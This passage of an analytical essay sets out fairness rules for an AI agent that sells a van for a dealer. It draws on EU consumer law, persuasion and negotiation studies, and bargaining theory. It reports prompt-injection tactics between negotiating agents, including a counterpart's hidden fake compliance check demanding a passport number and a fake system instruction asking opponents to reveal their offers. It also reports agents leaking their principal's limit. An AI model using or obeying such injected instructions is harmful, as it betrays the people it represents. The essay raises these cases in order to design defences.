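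Keeping the limit private also takes some care. The 17 language models that Liu tested stated their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In one negotiation, the company offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint if she got less than $145, and the company gave her exactly $145. A program that blocked unauthorized deals did not prevent these disclosures because it did not read the messages.

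A dealer could keep its lowest price, $6,000, out of the agent's instructions and put it in a separate program that approves or refuses each price the agent wants to offer. The agent could then truthfully tell a buyer that it doesn't know the dealer's lowest price, at least until the program's refusals gave it a good idea of the figure.

### Terms that the buyer can understand

A buyer who knows what is wrong with the van also needs to know what she is agreeing to pay. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that the parties did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. Article 4(2) exempts the main subject matter of the contract and the adequacy of the price from this review, but only if the wording is plain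 and intelligible.

Suppose a dealer in the EU sells the van at a fixed price of $9,700. A court applying the directive would not consider whether the price was too high if the contract stated it plainly, but the court could strike out a clause charging the buyer $80 a day for collecting the van late. The exemption resembles a process-only standard, because courts leave the price alone if the buyer could understand it. Individual countries may protect consumers more strictly.

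In *Kásler* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that plain wording requires more than clear grammar, because a consumer must be able to work out a term's economic consequences from clear and intelligible criteria. A Hungarian couple had borrowed forints under a mortgage loan that the bank tied to the Swiss franc. The bank converted the loan into francs at its buying rate but calculated the repayments at its higher selling rate. A borrower could understand the wording of both clauses and still not see that the gap between the rates made the loan more expensive.

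The van agent could create the same problem in ordinary English. Suppose it lowers its price from $9,700 to $9,200 but adds a service plan, worth nothing to the buyer, at $60 a month for 24 months. She will pay $9,200 + 24 × $60 = $10,640. The discount looks like a gain of $500, but the deal leaves her $640 worse off than not buying the van. Each sentence in the offer is plain, and she could do the sum herself, but the agent can do it instantly, so the rule should require it to state the total she will pay before she accepts.

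The directive may offer little protection against an agent that haggles. It covers only terms that the parties did not individually negotiate, so it excludes a price that the buyer bargained over, whether or not the wording is plain. The dealer's standard clauses remain covered even if the parties negotiated the price. But an AI agent, unlike a busy salesman, could offer to discuss every clause with every buyer. The dealer might then argue that the buyer could have influenced all of them, including the ones she never mentioned. A standard can close this gap by applying its rules on terms to the whole contract, even the parts that were open to discussion.

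Rules that merely make terms available achieve very little. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visits to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those who did spent too little time on it to have read more than a small part. A link to the full contract is therefore weak evidence that a buyer knows its terms, though people may take more care over a van than over software.

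Some economists have argued that a few buyers who read the contract carefully can protect everyone else, because a seller who wants those buyers' business has to offer good terms to all. Bakos and colleagues doubted that one or two readers in a thousand were enough. A negotiating agent weakens the argument further, since it can improve the terms only for buyers who ask about them. The agent should therefore tell the buyer, in the conversation itself, about any clause that could cost her a significant sum, including the amount and the circumstances in which she would have to pay it.

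The transcript can show that the agent did this but not that the buyer understood. The agent could ask her to state the total in her own words before accepting her agreement. If she writes "$9,200", it has to correct her. This adds a minute to the sale and gives the auditor better evidence than a ticked box.

### Deadlines and second thoughts

A buyer who has all the facts still needs time to use them. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 already bans traders from rushing consumers into a decision by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. The van agent's rules should include this ban under honesty.

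Real deadlines are harder to regulate, because the dealer could create one by calling a wholesaler after the buyer writes, just to hurry her. The rule can prevent this by requiring the agent to keep each offer open for 24 hours, with an exception for a sale that the dealer had booked before the buyer's first message. The agent must mention that booking in its first reply, not when the bargaining stalls. Under this rule, the dealer may have to turn down a better bid that arrives within the 24 hours.

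If the buyer has an AI agent of her own, a false deadline may matter less than other kinds of manipulation. In some of Liu's scenarios, the counterpart falsely claimed that its offer was about to expire. The share of negotiations in which the agent breached a duty to its principal then rose by only 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The share rose by 16 points when the counterpart's message contained a hidden instruction, such as a fake compliance check that demanded a passport number. A rule for the dealer's agent should therefore forbid hiding instructions to the buyer's agent in its messages.

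A standard can also give the buyer time to cancel after the sale. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lets consumers withdraw from most distance contracts within 14 days, counted from delivery for goods, without giving a reason. A buyer who makes the whole deal online and has the van delivered would normally have this right, but one who signs at the showroom would not. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their homes or at temporary locations. It does not cover sales made entirely online, so an American buyer who deals only with the van agent could not use it.

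Few buyers seem to use such rights. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Jeff Sovern (2014) surveyed sellers who had to offer a cooling-off period, and they reported that customers seldom canceled. Most customers may have been happy with what they had bought, but they may also have forgotten about the right or found canceling too much trouble. A low cancellation rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent's deals are good.

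Time before the sale probably protects a hesitant buyer better than the same amount of time afterwards. She keeps her money if she does nothing during the 24 hours before accepting, but during a withdrawal period she has to act to get it back. Only the withdrawal period lets her drive the van and have a mechanic look at it, though, so there is a case for having both.

A withdrawal period also costs the dealer money, and he may pass the cost on to buyers. In an invented example, if one buyer in 20 returned the van and each return cost him $600 in cleaning and relisting, the right to withdraw would cost him an average of $30 per sale. The cost would be much higher if people bought vans for a weekend move and then returned them. A reasonable charge for use would discourage that.

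The European Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to address manipulative interface design and unfair personalization, among other things. Its 2026 work program scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year. The European Parliament and member state governments would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes well over a year. A standard for the van agent should not depend on what the act may contain, but its author could set a date for reviewing the rules on time and pressure.

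### A rule set for the van agent

These rules replace the earlier drafts on truth, disclosure and time, and add rules on terms. The duties on respect, corrections and having a say still apply. The dollar thresholds and time limits are invented, and a different product would need different ones.

| Rule | Can the transcript verify it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Honesty** | | |
| Describe the van only in ways that the dealer's file supports. | No | Vehicle file |
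| Mention another bid only if it is real and still open, and give the correct amount. | No | Bid log and confirmation from the bidder |
| Never state the dealer's lowest price. If the buyer asks, give the standard refusal. | Yes | None |
| After calling an offer final, go no lower unless the buyer raises a new fact about the van. | Yes | None |
| Send no hidden or disguised instructions to a buyer's AI agent. | Yes, if it preserves the full text of every message | None |
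| **Information** | | |
| Before the buyer accepts, correct every mistake about the van that appears in the conversation. | Partly | Vehicle file |
| Before naming a price, list all safety faults and any defect that would cost $200 or more to repair. | No | Vehicle file and inspection report |
| **Terms** | | |
| Before the buyer accepts, state everything she will pay as one figure and ask her to repeat it. | Partly | Contract, to check the figure |
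| Explain any other clause that could cost her more than $200. | Partly | Contract |
| **Time** | | |
| Keep each offer open for 24 hours, unless the first reply mentioned an earlier booking. | Partly | Dated record of the booking |
| Let the buyer return the van within three days of delivery, for a reasonable charge for use. | No | Return and refund records |

The honest sale at $9,700 can pass all of these rules, since none limits the price. The invented bid fails at any price, but the auditor can't tell this from the transcript.

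Liu had a similar difficulty. A program could detect from the log alone when an agent revealed a limit or accepted a deal without permission. Liu proposed using a language model to judge whether an agent had made false claims to the counterpart, but left its verdicts out of the published results.

The dealer holds most of the other evidence, so the standard also has to specify how he keeps it. The vehicle file, the bid log and the bookings need dates, and he must not be able to change old entries without leaving a record of the change. The rules should also cover his staff. Otherwise a salesman could phone the buyer after the chat and tell her about a bidder who doesn't exist, and the lie wouldn't appear in the agent's transcript.

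## Checking whether the process stays fair when the AI is far more able

The rules limit what the van agent may do to the buyer, but they don't make her any better at bargaining. Without breaking them, the agent can recall every word she has written, instantly work out the cost of a service plan and draw on thousands of earlier sales.

A fair process can mean that both sides follow rules of conduct, such as not lying, hiding terms or setting a five-minute deadline. A party can follow these rules however capable it is. A fair process can also mean that both sides are about equally able to negotiate, for instance to notice a mistake, weigh an argument or tell when to hold out for a lower price. An AI agent selling a van for a dealer can't make the buyer equally able through restraint alone, because a buyer who doesn't know what vans sell for won't find out just because the agent doesn't lie.

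Even a rule that applies equally to both sides can favor the abler one. The duty to allow corrections lets either side reopen the price if it can show there was a mistake. Suppose ten mistakes each cost the dealer $300 and ten others each cost a buyer $300. The dealer's AI agent finds all ten that hurt the dealer and recovers $3,000, while the buyers find only three of theirs and recover $900. The standard can fix this by requiring the agent to report every pricing mistake it can find in the file, whichever side it hurts. But the standard can't require the agent to tell the buyer when to hold out for a lower price, because the agent would then be working against the dealer.

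An auditor who finds that the agent followed every conduct rule can certify its conduct, but not that the buyer had an equal chance. To certify that, the auditor would need evidence about how much negotiating ability changes the price.

### Four markets in one office

Project Deal, an office marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025 and described in April 2026, provides some of that evidence. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same 69 employees and the same belongings for sale. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants rated the results of all four before they learned which one was real.

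Opus agents got better prices. Anthropic compared sales of the same item across 782 deals and estimated that a seller with Opus received $2.68 more than one with Haiku, and that a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are 13% and 12% of the average price, which was $20.05. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices of aggressive sellers.

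Anthropic could compare only the deals that took place, so it cautions that the estimates may overstate the advantage if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. The people who had Haiku would still have been at a disadvantage in that case, because finding opportunities is also part of a negotiator's ability.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. An average near 4 doesn't necessarily mean that people thought their own deals were fair. If 1 means unfair to the buyer and 7 means unfair to the seller, a buyer who felt cheated would give a low rating and a seller who felt cheated would give a high one. Their ratings could average 4 even though both had noticed their losses.

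The prices show the disadvantage of having Haiku much more clearly than the participants' opinions do. Opus users rated their satisfaction with their deals only 0.217 points higher than Haiku users did on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That could also be chance, although a sample this small could miss a real difference.

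Project Deal measured agents bargaining with other agents, so no person negotiated directly with Opus. The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic's staff, trading with colleagues, and each had $100 from the company to spend, so they had less reason to press each other than a dealer's agent and a private buyer would.

### More persuasive than champion debaters

Research on persuasion compares AI models with people directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader without knowing whether it was an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

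The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had 21 days' notice. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm.

| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
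|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

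In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage in changing attitudes to how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the more claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. The honesty rules for the van agent therefore matter a great deal, but they still allow it to send the buyer 37 true claims that all favor the van.

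Persuasion of this kind could change the buyer's limit as well as the price. Suppose the agent's praise convinces her that the van is worth $10,800 to her instead of $10,000. If she pays $10,300, she appears to gain $500, but if she returns to her earlier view a month later, she will think she overpaid by $300. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A buyer who returned to her earlier view that slowly would already have paid for the van.

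None of these people were bargaining, though. They had no price to defend, and giving away part of a £1 bonus cost them little. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the persuaders they tested.

### People who bargained with GPT-5.4

The AI's advantage largely disappeared in a simple bargaining game. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 participants, mostly students, at the University of Osaka divided 100 points with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. One player proposed a split, and the other accepted it or made a counteroffer. The game allowed at most three proposals, and the points lost value with each delay.

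GPT-5.4 offered people 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening proposals. Participants who moved first earned an average of 56.3 points against GPT-5.4 and 51.4 against a person, partly because they offered GPT-5.4 less. Those who moved second earned 36.7 against GPT-5.4 and 38.0 against a person.

This is good evidence that a capable model needn't be a tough bargainer. It is weaker evidence about the van case, because both players could see all 100 points and exchanged only numbers. The model had no private limit to guard, no arguments to make, and no memory of earlier rounds.

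Two other studies that Fu and colleagues review resemble a sale more closely. Chen and Huang (2026) had people playing retailers negotiate wholesale prices and quantities with language models playing suppliers. In most conditions the results were similar to those of negotiations between people, but the models obtained higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Shen and Jin (2024) found that consumers in hypothetical negotiations asked for smaller changes in their counteroffers when they faced an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds. A van buyer who believes this might treat $9,700 as a calculated price when it is only an opening bid.

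Negotiation experiments between language models also suggest that a more capable or better-informed agent does not always win. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the agent with more information usually ended up with less of the surplus. When only the seller was fully informed and both sides ran on Claude Opus 4.7, the buyer's gain exceeded the seller's by 41% of the surplus. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side valued but often failed to use it to get a better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a more capable buyer left more of the surplus to the seller.

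These results don't contradict Project Deal, where Opus won, but they mean that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how it bargains. The instructions may matter a lot. The model in Osaka received little more than the rules, its role and the offers so far, but a dealer who wants high prices can test several prompts and keep the most profitable one. An auditor should therefore measure the prices a particular agent obtains from people rather than infer them from the model's name.

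### An agent for the buyer

If the dealer's agent is a much better bargainer, the buyer could use an equally good one. Anthropic's estimates suggest that this would nearly cancel the advantage. Upgrading the seller's agent from Haiku to Opus would raise the price by $2.68, and upgrading the buyer's would lower it by $2.45, for a net increase of 23 cents. This assumes that the two effects can simply be added together and that each agent serves its user faithfully.

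The agents must also be equally good in practice. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* found that when agents negotiated retail prices, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have in an even match, which would be $160 on an $8,000 van. Even two copies of the same model may perform differently, depending on what their owners tell them. *Agentic Interactions* compared people who bargained for themselves with people who wrote instructions for agents. The results varied at least as much with agents, and they depended on who had written the instructions. Anthropic, by contrast, found that aggressive instructions had little effect. Perhaps other kinds of instructions made a difference, or perhaps Anthropic's setting was too friendly for any instructions to matter.

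Agents also have weaknesses that people don't. In a negotiation competition described by MIT Sloan, one agent sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers, from opening to best and final, and promising that it would not see the answers. The van rules already forbid such messages, but a buyer's agent will also meet dealers who follow no rules.

Finally, the other side may treat a buyer worse because she uses an agent. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 participants divide points in groups of three. Every player was human, but the screen labeled some of them "AI". In mixed groups, players labeled "AI" earned about 18% less per round, and the gap was nearly the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. A salesman at the dealership might also offer the buyer's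 agent a worse deal than he would offer her. The standard can forbid the dealer's staff and agent from offering a buyer worse terms because software writes her messages.

The dealer should not choose or supply the buyer's agent, since he would have little reason to pick a good one. A marketplace operator could offer all buyers an agent, let buyers use a different one if they prefer, and check that those who use the operator's agent pay no more than those who bring their own.

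### An adviser who gains nothing from the sale

Many people would rather make the decisions themselves and have an AI advise them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) gave players in a trading game an AI that could suggest moves, comment on their proposals or act for them. Players preferred the AI that made suggestions but gained the most from the one that acted for them. Advice helps only if people follow it, and some of the players' changes evidently made the AI's proposals worse.

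Advice can still help the van buyer a lot when it gives her a fact she lacks. If an adviser tells her that similar vans sell for $7,500, she has a good reason to refuse $9,700, however well the agent argues. She can also show the adviser the agent's 37 claims and ask what they leave out. The registration of a field trial, *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describes a way to measure the benefit. Participants receive different kinds of AI help and contact real sellers of second-hand goods, and the researchers record the discount each participant gets.

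The standard should require that the adviser have no stake in the sale, because disclosing a stake is not enough. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalog, a fifth of which they had secretly designated as sponsored. When an ordinary search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered that only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant reduction. A van adviser that earns a commission from the dealer could therefore do more harm than no adviser, even if it discloses the commission.

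### Restraining the dealer's agent

The dealer could also restrict his own agent by banning personalized persuasion, but the evidence on personalization is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a larger body of experiments by Hackenburg's group in which tailoring had only small effects and factual detail mattered more. If the Hackenburg results hold for sales, the ban would leave the agent with most of its advantage.

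A broad ban could also stop the agent from being useful. If the buyer says she tows a trailer, the agent should tell her what the van can tow. The rule can let the agent use what she has told it to answer her questions, but forbid it from choosing arguments based on guesses about her personality or on data from outside the conversation. This rule is worth having to protect her privacy and dignity, even if it hardly changes the price.

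More time helps the buyer only if she can spend it away from the agent. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system doesn't tire and can keep talking for as long as the other person likes. A long conversation may wear the buyer down without affecting the agent. The rule that keeps each offer open for 24 hours should therefore also forbid the agent from messaging her during that period unless she writes first.

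Having 24 hours to reconsider may not be enough to change a buyer's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion had faded after several months, but they did not measure it after a day. Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted those books, the share who preferred their book to a dollar then fell by only about five percentage points. Most people who had kept their book still kept it. A buyer will get more from the 24 hours if she uses them to compare prices or talk to an adviser.

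Slowing the AI down was the only restriction that closed the gap in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after roughly 90 seconds, to match the coached debaters. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over them fell from 4.1 points to zero.

That made the AI as persuasive as a coached champion debater. Such a debater is about twice as persuasive as a random member of the public, so the AI would still outmatch a van buyer. People also felt they learned less from the slower AI, so a word limit has to exempt the list of defects and the explanation of the contract. Otherwise the dealer could cite the limit as a reason for leaving the gearbox off the list.

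The dealer could use a weaker model instead. Buyers in Anthropic's market paid less when Haiku was selling in place of Opus. But a weaker model may also make more mistakes about the van, and it would put the dealer at a disadvantage whenever a buyer brings a strong agent. The dealer would also find it hard to decide which ability to reduce, since a model that calculates badly would hurt both sides and one that argues badly might still refuse to lower its price. Limiting how many sales arguments the model may volunteer is easier to write and to check, and the model can still answer questions accurately.

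However the AI is weakened, the buyer still doesn't learn what similar vans cost. Of these remedies, an independent adviser or a good agent of her own is the most direct way to give her that information, and a quiet 24 hours gives her the chance to use it.

### The practiced salesman

A dealer may object that people have always bargained with others who are better at it. A salesman with 20 years' experience sells vans to people who have never bought one, and hardly anyone thinks this alone makes the sales unfair. Courts sometimes take unequal bargaining power into account, but they don't cancel a contract merely because one side was cleverer. Skill often takes effort to acquire, and a rule against using it would discourage people from learning. If a gifted salesman may honestly get $9,700 for the van, it is hard to see why an AI may not.

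This reply is strong for a single sale. The buyer gains the same $300 whether she deals with a salesman or an AI agent. Someone who accepts the salesman's price has little reason to reject the agent's if the buyer understood the terms, had time to decide and heard no lies.

Shopping around protects a buyer less when the same AI agent handles most of the market. Suppose ten dealers sell similar vans and their salesmen vary in skill, so that the same buyer would pay anywhere from $7,800 to $9,400 (invented figures). If she visits three of them, she will probably avoid the worst price. If all ten use the same agent, she has no chance of meeting a poor salesman and may be quoted about $9,400 everywhere, unless she gets the dealers to compete.

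A good salesman has off days and limited hours. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, point out that AI agents can combine warmth with dominance, which few people can sustain, and can conduct thousands of negotiations at once. They propose using these abilities for research and leave open which combination of traits gets the best results. A company that sells negotiating agents could run the same experiments to find the combination that buyers resist least.

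Scale also has an advantage, because an operator can test one agent thoroughly and correct it in every dealership at once, which nobody can do with a thousand salesmen. Whether an agent is more dangerous than the salesmen it replaces depends partly on whether anyone does this.

The buyer is also less likely to know how skilled her opponent is or what methods it uses. People who haggle with a car salesman expect pressure, and they often bring a friend. In the e-book experiment, when the chatbot was told to hide its intentions, 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, but only 14.6% reported noticing any bias. Human salesmen can hide their methods too, so this is a difference of degree. But the defense that she accepted a more skillful opponent assumes that she had some idea of the gap in skill. Telling her that she is talking to an AI only partly informs her, because an AI may bargain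 as softly as the one in Osaka or as profitably as a dealer can make it.

The operator can measure the gap by randomly assigning some buyers a capable agent of their own, then comparing what buyers with and without one pay for similar vans. If buyers who bargain alone pay $1,000 more, the conduct rules have not made up for the difference in ability, even if every transcript passes.

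## Choosing a rule for a fair division

A distributive standard needs a rule for deciding which price is fair. The operator's experiment wouldn't establish that rule, even if it showed that buyers who bargain alone pay $1,000 more. An equal split is the most familiar rule, but economists have proposed others, and these can lead to different prices even when everyone agrees on the facts. To compare the rules, assume for now that the dealer, the buyer and the auditor all know both limits, $6,000 and $10,000.

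### Three rules, one price

The simplest rule gives both sides the same money gain, so the van sells for $8,000. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, derived from general axioms a family of rules that keep the two sides' gains in a fixed proportion, which here is one to one.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) measured gains by utility, a number for how much a person wants an outcome. Let *D* be the dealer's utility from the sale and *B* the buyer's, with no deal counting as zero for both. The Nash solution is the price that maximizes *D* × *B*. Nash assumed that both people are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about what the other wants.

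*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed an alternative that compares each side's gain with the most it could get. Let *D*\* be the dealer's utility if he sells at $10,000 and *B*\* the buyer's if she pays $6,000. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the price at which *D* / *D*\* = *B* / *B*\*, so both sides get the same fraction of their best possible result.

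If both sides value every dollar equally, all three rules give $8,000. The Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' gains, is 2,000 × 2,000 = 4,000,000 at that price, compared with 3,000 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 at $9,000. Each side could gain at most $4,000, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each half of that. Nash pointed out that when money is a good enough measure of utility, both bargainers make the same profit.

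### A buyer who hates to gamble

Now suppose the buyer's utility is the square root of her gain. She would be as happy with a guaranteed gain of $1,000 as with a coin toss for $4,000 or nothing, although the toss is worth $2,000 on average. The dealer sells many vans, so good and bad results average out for him, and he still values every dollar equally.

| Rule | Price if both value money linearly | Price if the buyer is cautious |
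|---|---|---|
| Equal money gains | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $8,000 | $8,472 |
| Nash | $8,000 | $8,667 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction, *t*, of its best possible utility. The dealer gains $4,000 × *t*. The buyer's utility is the square root of her gain, so she needs only $4,000 × *t*² to reach the same fraction. The two gains must add up to $4,000, so *t* + *t*² = 1 and *t* is about 0.618. So the dealer gains $2,472 and the price is $8,472.

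At a price *p*, the Nash product is (*p* − 6,000) × √(10,000 − *p*). Raising the price from $8,000 to $8,100 increases the dealer's utility by 5% but lowers the buyer's by only about 2.5%, so the product rises. The product peaks at $8,667, where the dealer's gain in dollars is twice the buyer's.

Both rules give the more cautious party a worse price. This is plausible as a prediction, since someone who is afraid of losing the deal will settle for less, but it is harder to defend as a standard of fairness. The buyer is paying a definite price for a van, so her dislike of gambling gives the dealer no obvious claim to another $667. Private buyers will also usually be more cautious than dealers, so the Nash rule would repeatedly move money from buyers to dealers.

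A defender of Kalai-Smorodinsky can reply that equal money gains aren't neutral either. At $8,000, the dealer gets 50% of his best possible utility and the buyer gets 71% of hers. If fairness is about utility rather than money, that split favors the buyer, and Kalai-Smorodinsky corrects this by giving each side 62%.

Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that the Nash solution can give a more cautious player better terms, rather than worse ones, when the agreement itself is a gamble that might leave that player worse off than no deal. Buying a van without an inspection could be such a gamble, because the gearbox might fail the next week.

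The equal-gains rule avoids the problem of caution only because it measures gains in money. If it instead equated the dealer's gain in dollars with the square root of the buyer's, the price would be about $6,063. The same calculation in thousands of dollars gives about $7,562. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on the units in this way, since multiplying all of one side's utilities by the same number doesn't change the resulting price. For the same reason, they make no allowance for a poor buyer to whom every dollar matters ten times as much.

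Maximizing the sum of the two utilities would take her need into account, but it works badly here. If both sides value money equally, the sum is $4,000 at every price between the limits, so the rule doesn't pick one. If the buyer gets even slightly more out of each dollar, the rule sets the price at $6,000 and gives her the whole surplus. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) gives a similar example, in which one player gets everything because that makes the total slightly larger.

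### Deals that nobody would have chosen

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions share most of their axioms. Both select a deal that can't be made better for everyone, treat the two sides alike, and don't depend on the units of utility. They differ on what should happen when the range of possible deals changes.

Nash's remaining axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some deals become impossible but the chosen one is still available, the choice should stay the same. He reasoned that two people who would settle on $8,000 should be willing to rule out other prices in advance.

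Suppose a marketplace caps van prices at $9,000, and both sides value money linearly. The Nash price stays at $8,000. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each side the same fraction of its best possible gain, and the cap lowers the dealer's best possible gain from $4,000 to $3,000 while the buyer's stays at $4,000. The price under this rule therefore falls to about $7,714, saving the buyer $286, even though the original price was already below the cap.

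Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with monotonicity. Roughly, if the range of possible deals widens in a party's favor, that party should not end up worse off. The Nash solution can violate this. For example, the dealer might have fixed the van's price, leaving the parties to agree on a package of repairs and extras or on a draw between packages. One package gives the dealer a gain of $4,000 and the buyer nothing, another gives the buyer $4,000 and the dealer nothing, and a compromise gives each $3,000. Both rules select the compromise. The dealer then adds a package worth $4,000 to him and $2,800 to her. For any given gain to him, she can now get at least as much as before. But 4,000 × 2,800 is more than 3,000 × 3,000, so the Nash solution moves to the new package and she loses $200. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a draw between the new package and the one that gives her $4,000,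 weighted so that each side gains $3,077 on average.

In *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, Rachmilevitch notes that among rules that share the common axioms, only the Nash solution is independent of irrelevant alternatives and only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is monotonic. A designer who wants both properties must therefore give up another, such as treating the two sides alike.

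The choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions matters more in some deals than in others. Steinerberger rescaled each side's best possible utility to 1 and found that the two solutions lie farthest apart when one side can get its maximum while the other still gets half of its own. The Nash solution then gives them 1 and ½, and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each ⅔. Steinerberger comments that Kalai-Smorodinsky gives no weight to the stronger side's advantage, while Nash perhaps gives it too much. The straight-line distance between the two results is 0.372. For the cautious van buyer, it is only about 0.06, or $195 on the price.

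*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which concerns cooperation between agents who cannot influence each other, rejects the idea that equal fractions are fair. It ties fairness between two players to splitting the gains equally or according to their power. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) argues that keeping the fractions equal can hold the total gain far below what is possible. This wouldn't matter if the parties bargained only over the price of a van, since a higher price just moves money between them, but it could if they also bargained over repairs and delivery.

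### What a better alternative is worth

All three rules measure each side's gain against what it would have without a deal. Suppose another buyer likes the van just as much but can get an equivalent one elsewhere for $9,000, which becomes her limit. The surplus is then $3,000, and equal gains give a price of $7,500, while the buyer without that option pays $8,000. In general, the equal-gains price is the average of the two sides' limits, so when a better alternative lowers a buyer's limit, her price falls by half as much.

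A worse alternative costs the buyer money in the same way. Suppose her old van broke down on Friday and she would now pay up to $14,000 rather than lose her delivery contract. The midpoint is then $10,000, and each side gains $4,000. The division is equal under the rule, but she pays another $2,000 because of the breakdown.

Some economists think a fair rule should respond to alternatives. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution*, proposed a solution that always gives a party more when its fallback improves, and described this as "in agreement with intuition". That intuition is reasonable. If the buyer who could get a van for $9,000 paid $8,000, she would gain only $1,000 from the deal, while the dealer would gain $2,000. She may also have spent a weekend finding the other van, and buyers would have less reason to shop around if it didn't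 affect the price.

The objection to the equal-gains rule is that people often have poor alternatives through no fault of their own. If other dealers refuse to sell to a buyer because of her race, her limit rises, and the equal-gains price rises with it. An auditor who applied the rule would record the higher price as fair. The rule also gives the dealer a reason to make the buyer's alternatives worse. If he bought the $9,000 van, he would raise the "fair" price of his own by $500.

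In a well-known model by Ariel Rubinstein, the parties take turns making offers and lose something when agreement is delayed. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* notes that one can derive each side's bargaining power from how much it discounts the future. A buyer who needs a van by Monday has less of this power than a dealer who can wait, so a rule that divides gains according to power would give her less of the surplus. Such negotiations tend to go that way, but it is odd to call the result fair, since most people turn to a fairness standard to limit what power can do.

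A deal has to beat each party's alternative, but the alternatives don't also have to be the starting point for the split. A rule could charge both buyers $8,000, which is within both their limits, and charge less only to a buyer who could get an equivalent van for less. The rule would need a source for the common price, such as what informed buyers pay for similar vans. This works well for ordinary goods with many sales to compare, but it would help little with a painting or a one-off contract, where the parties' own alternatives may be the only guide.

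### Distance from the fair price

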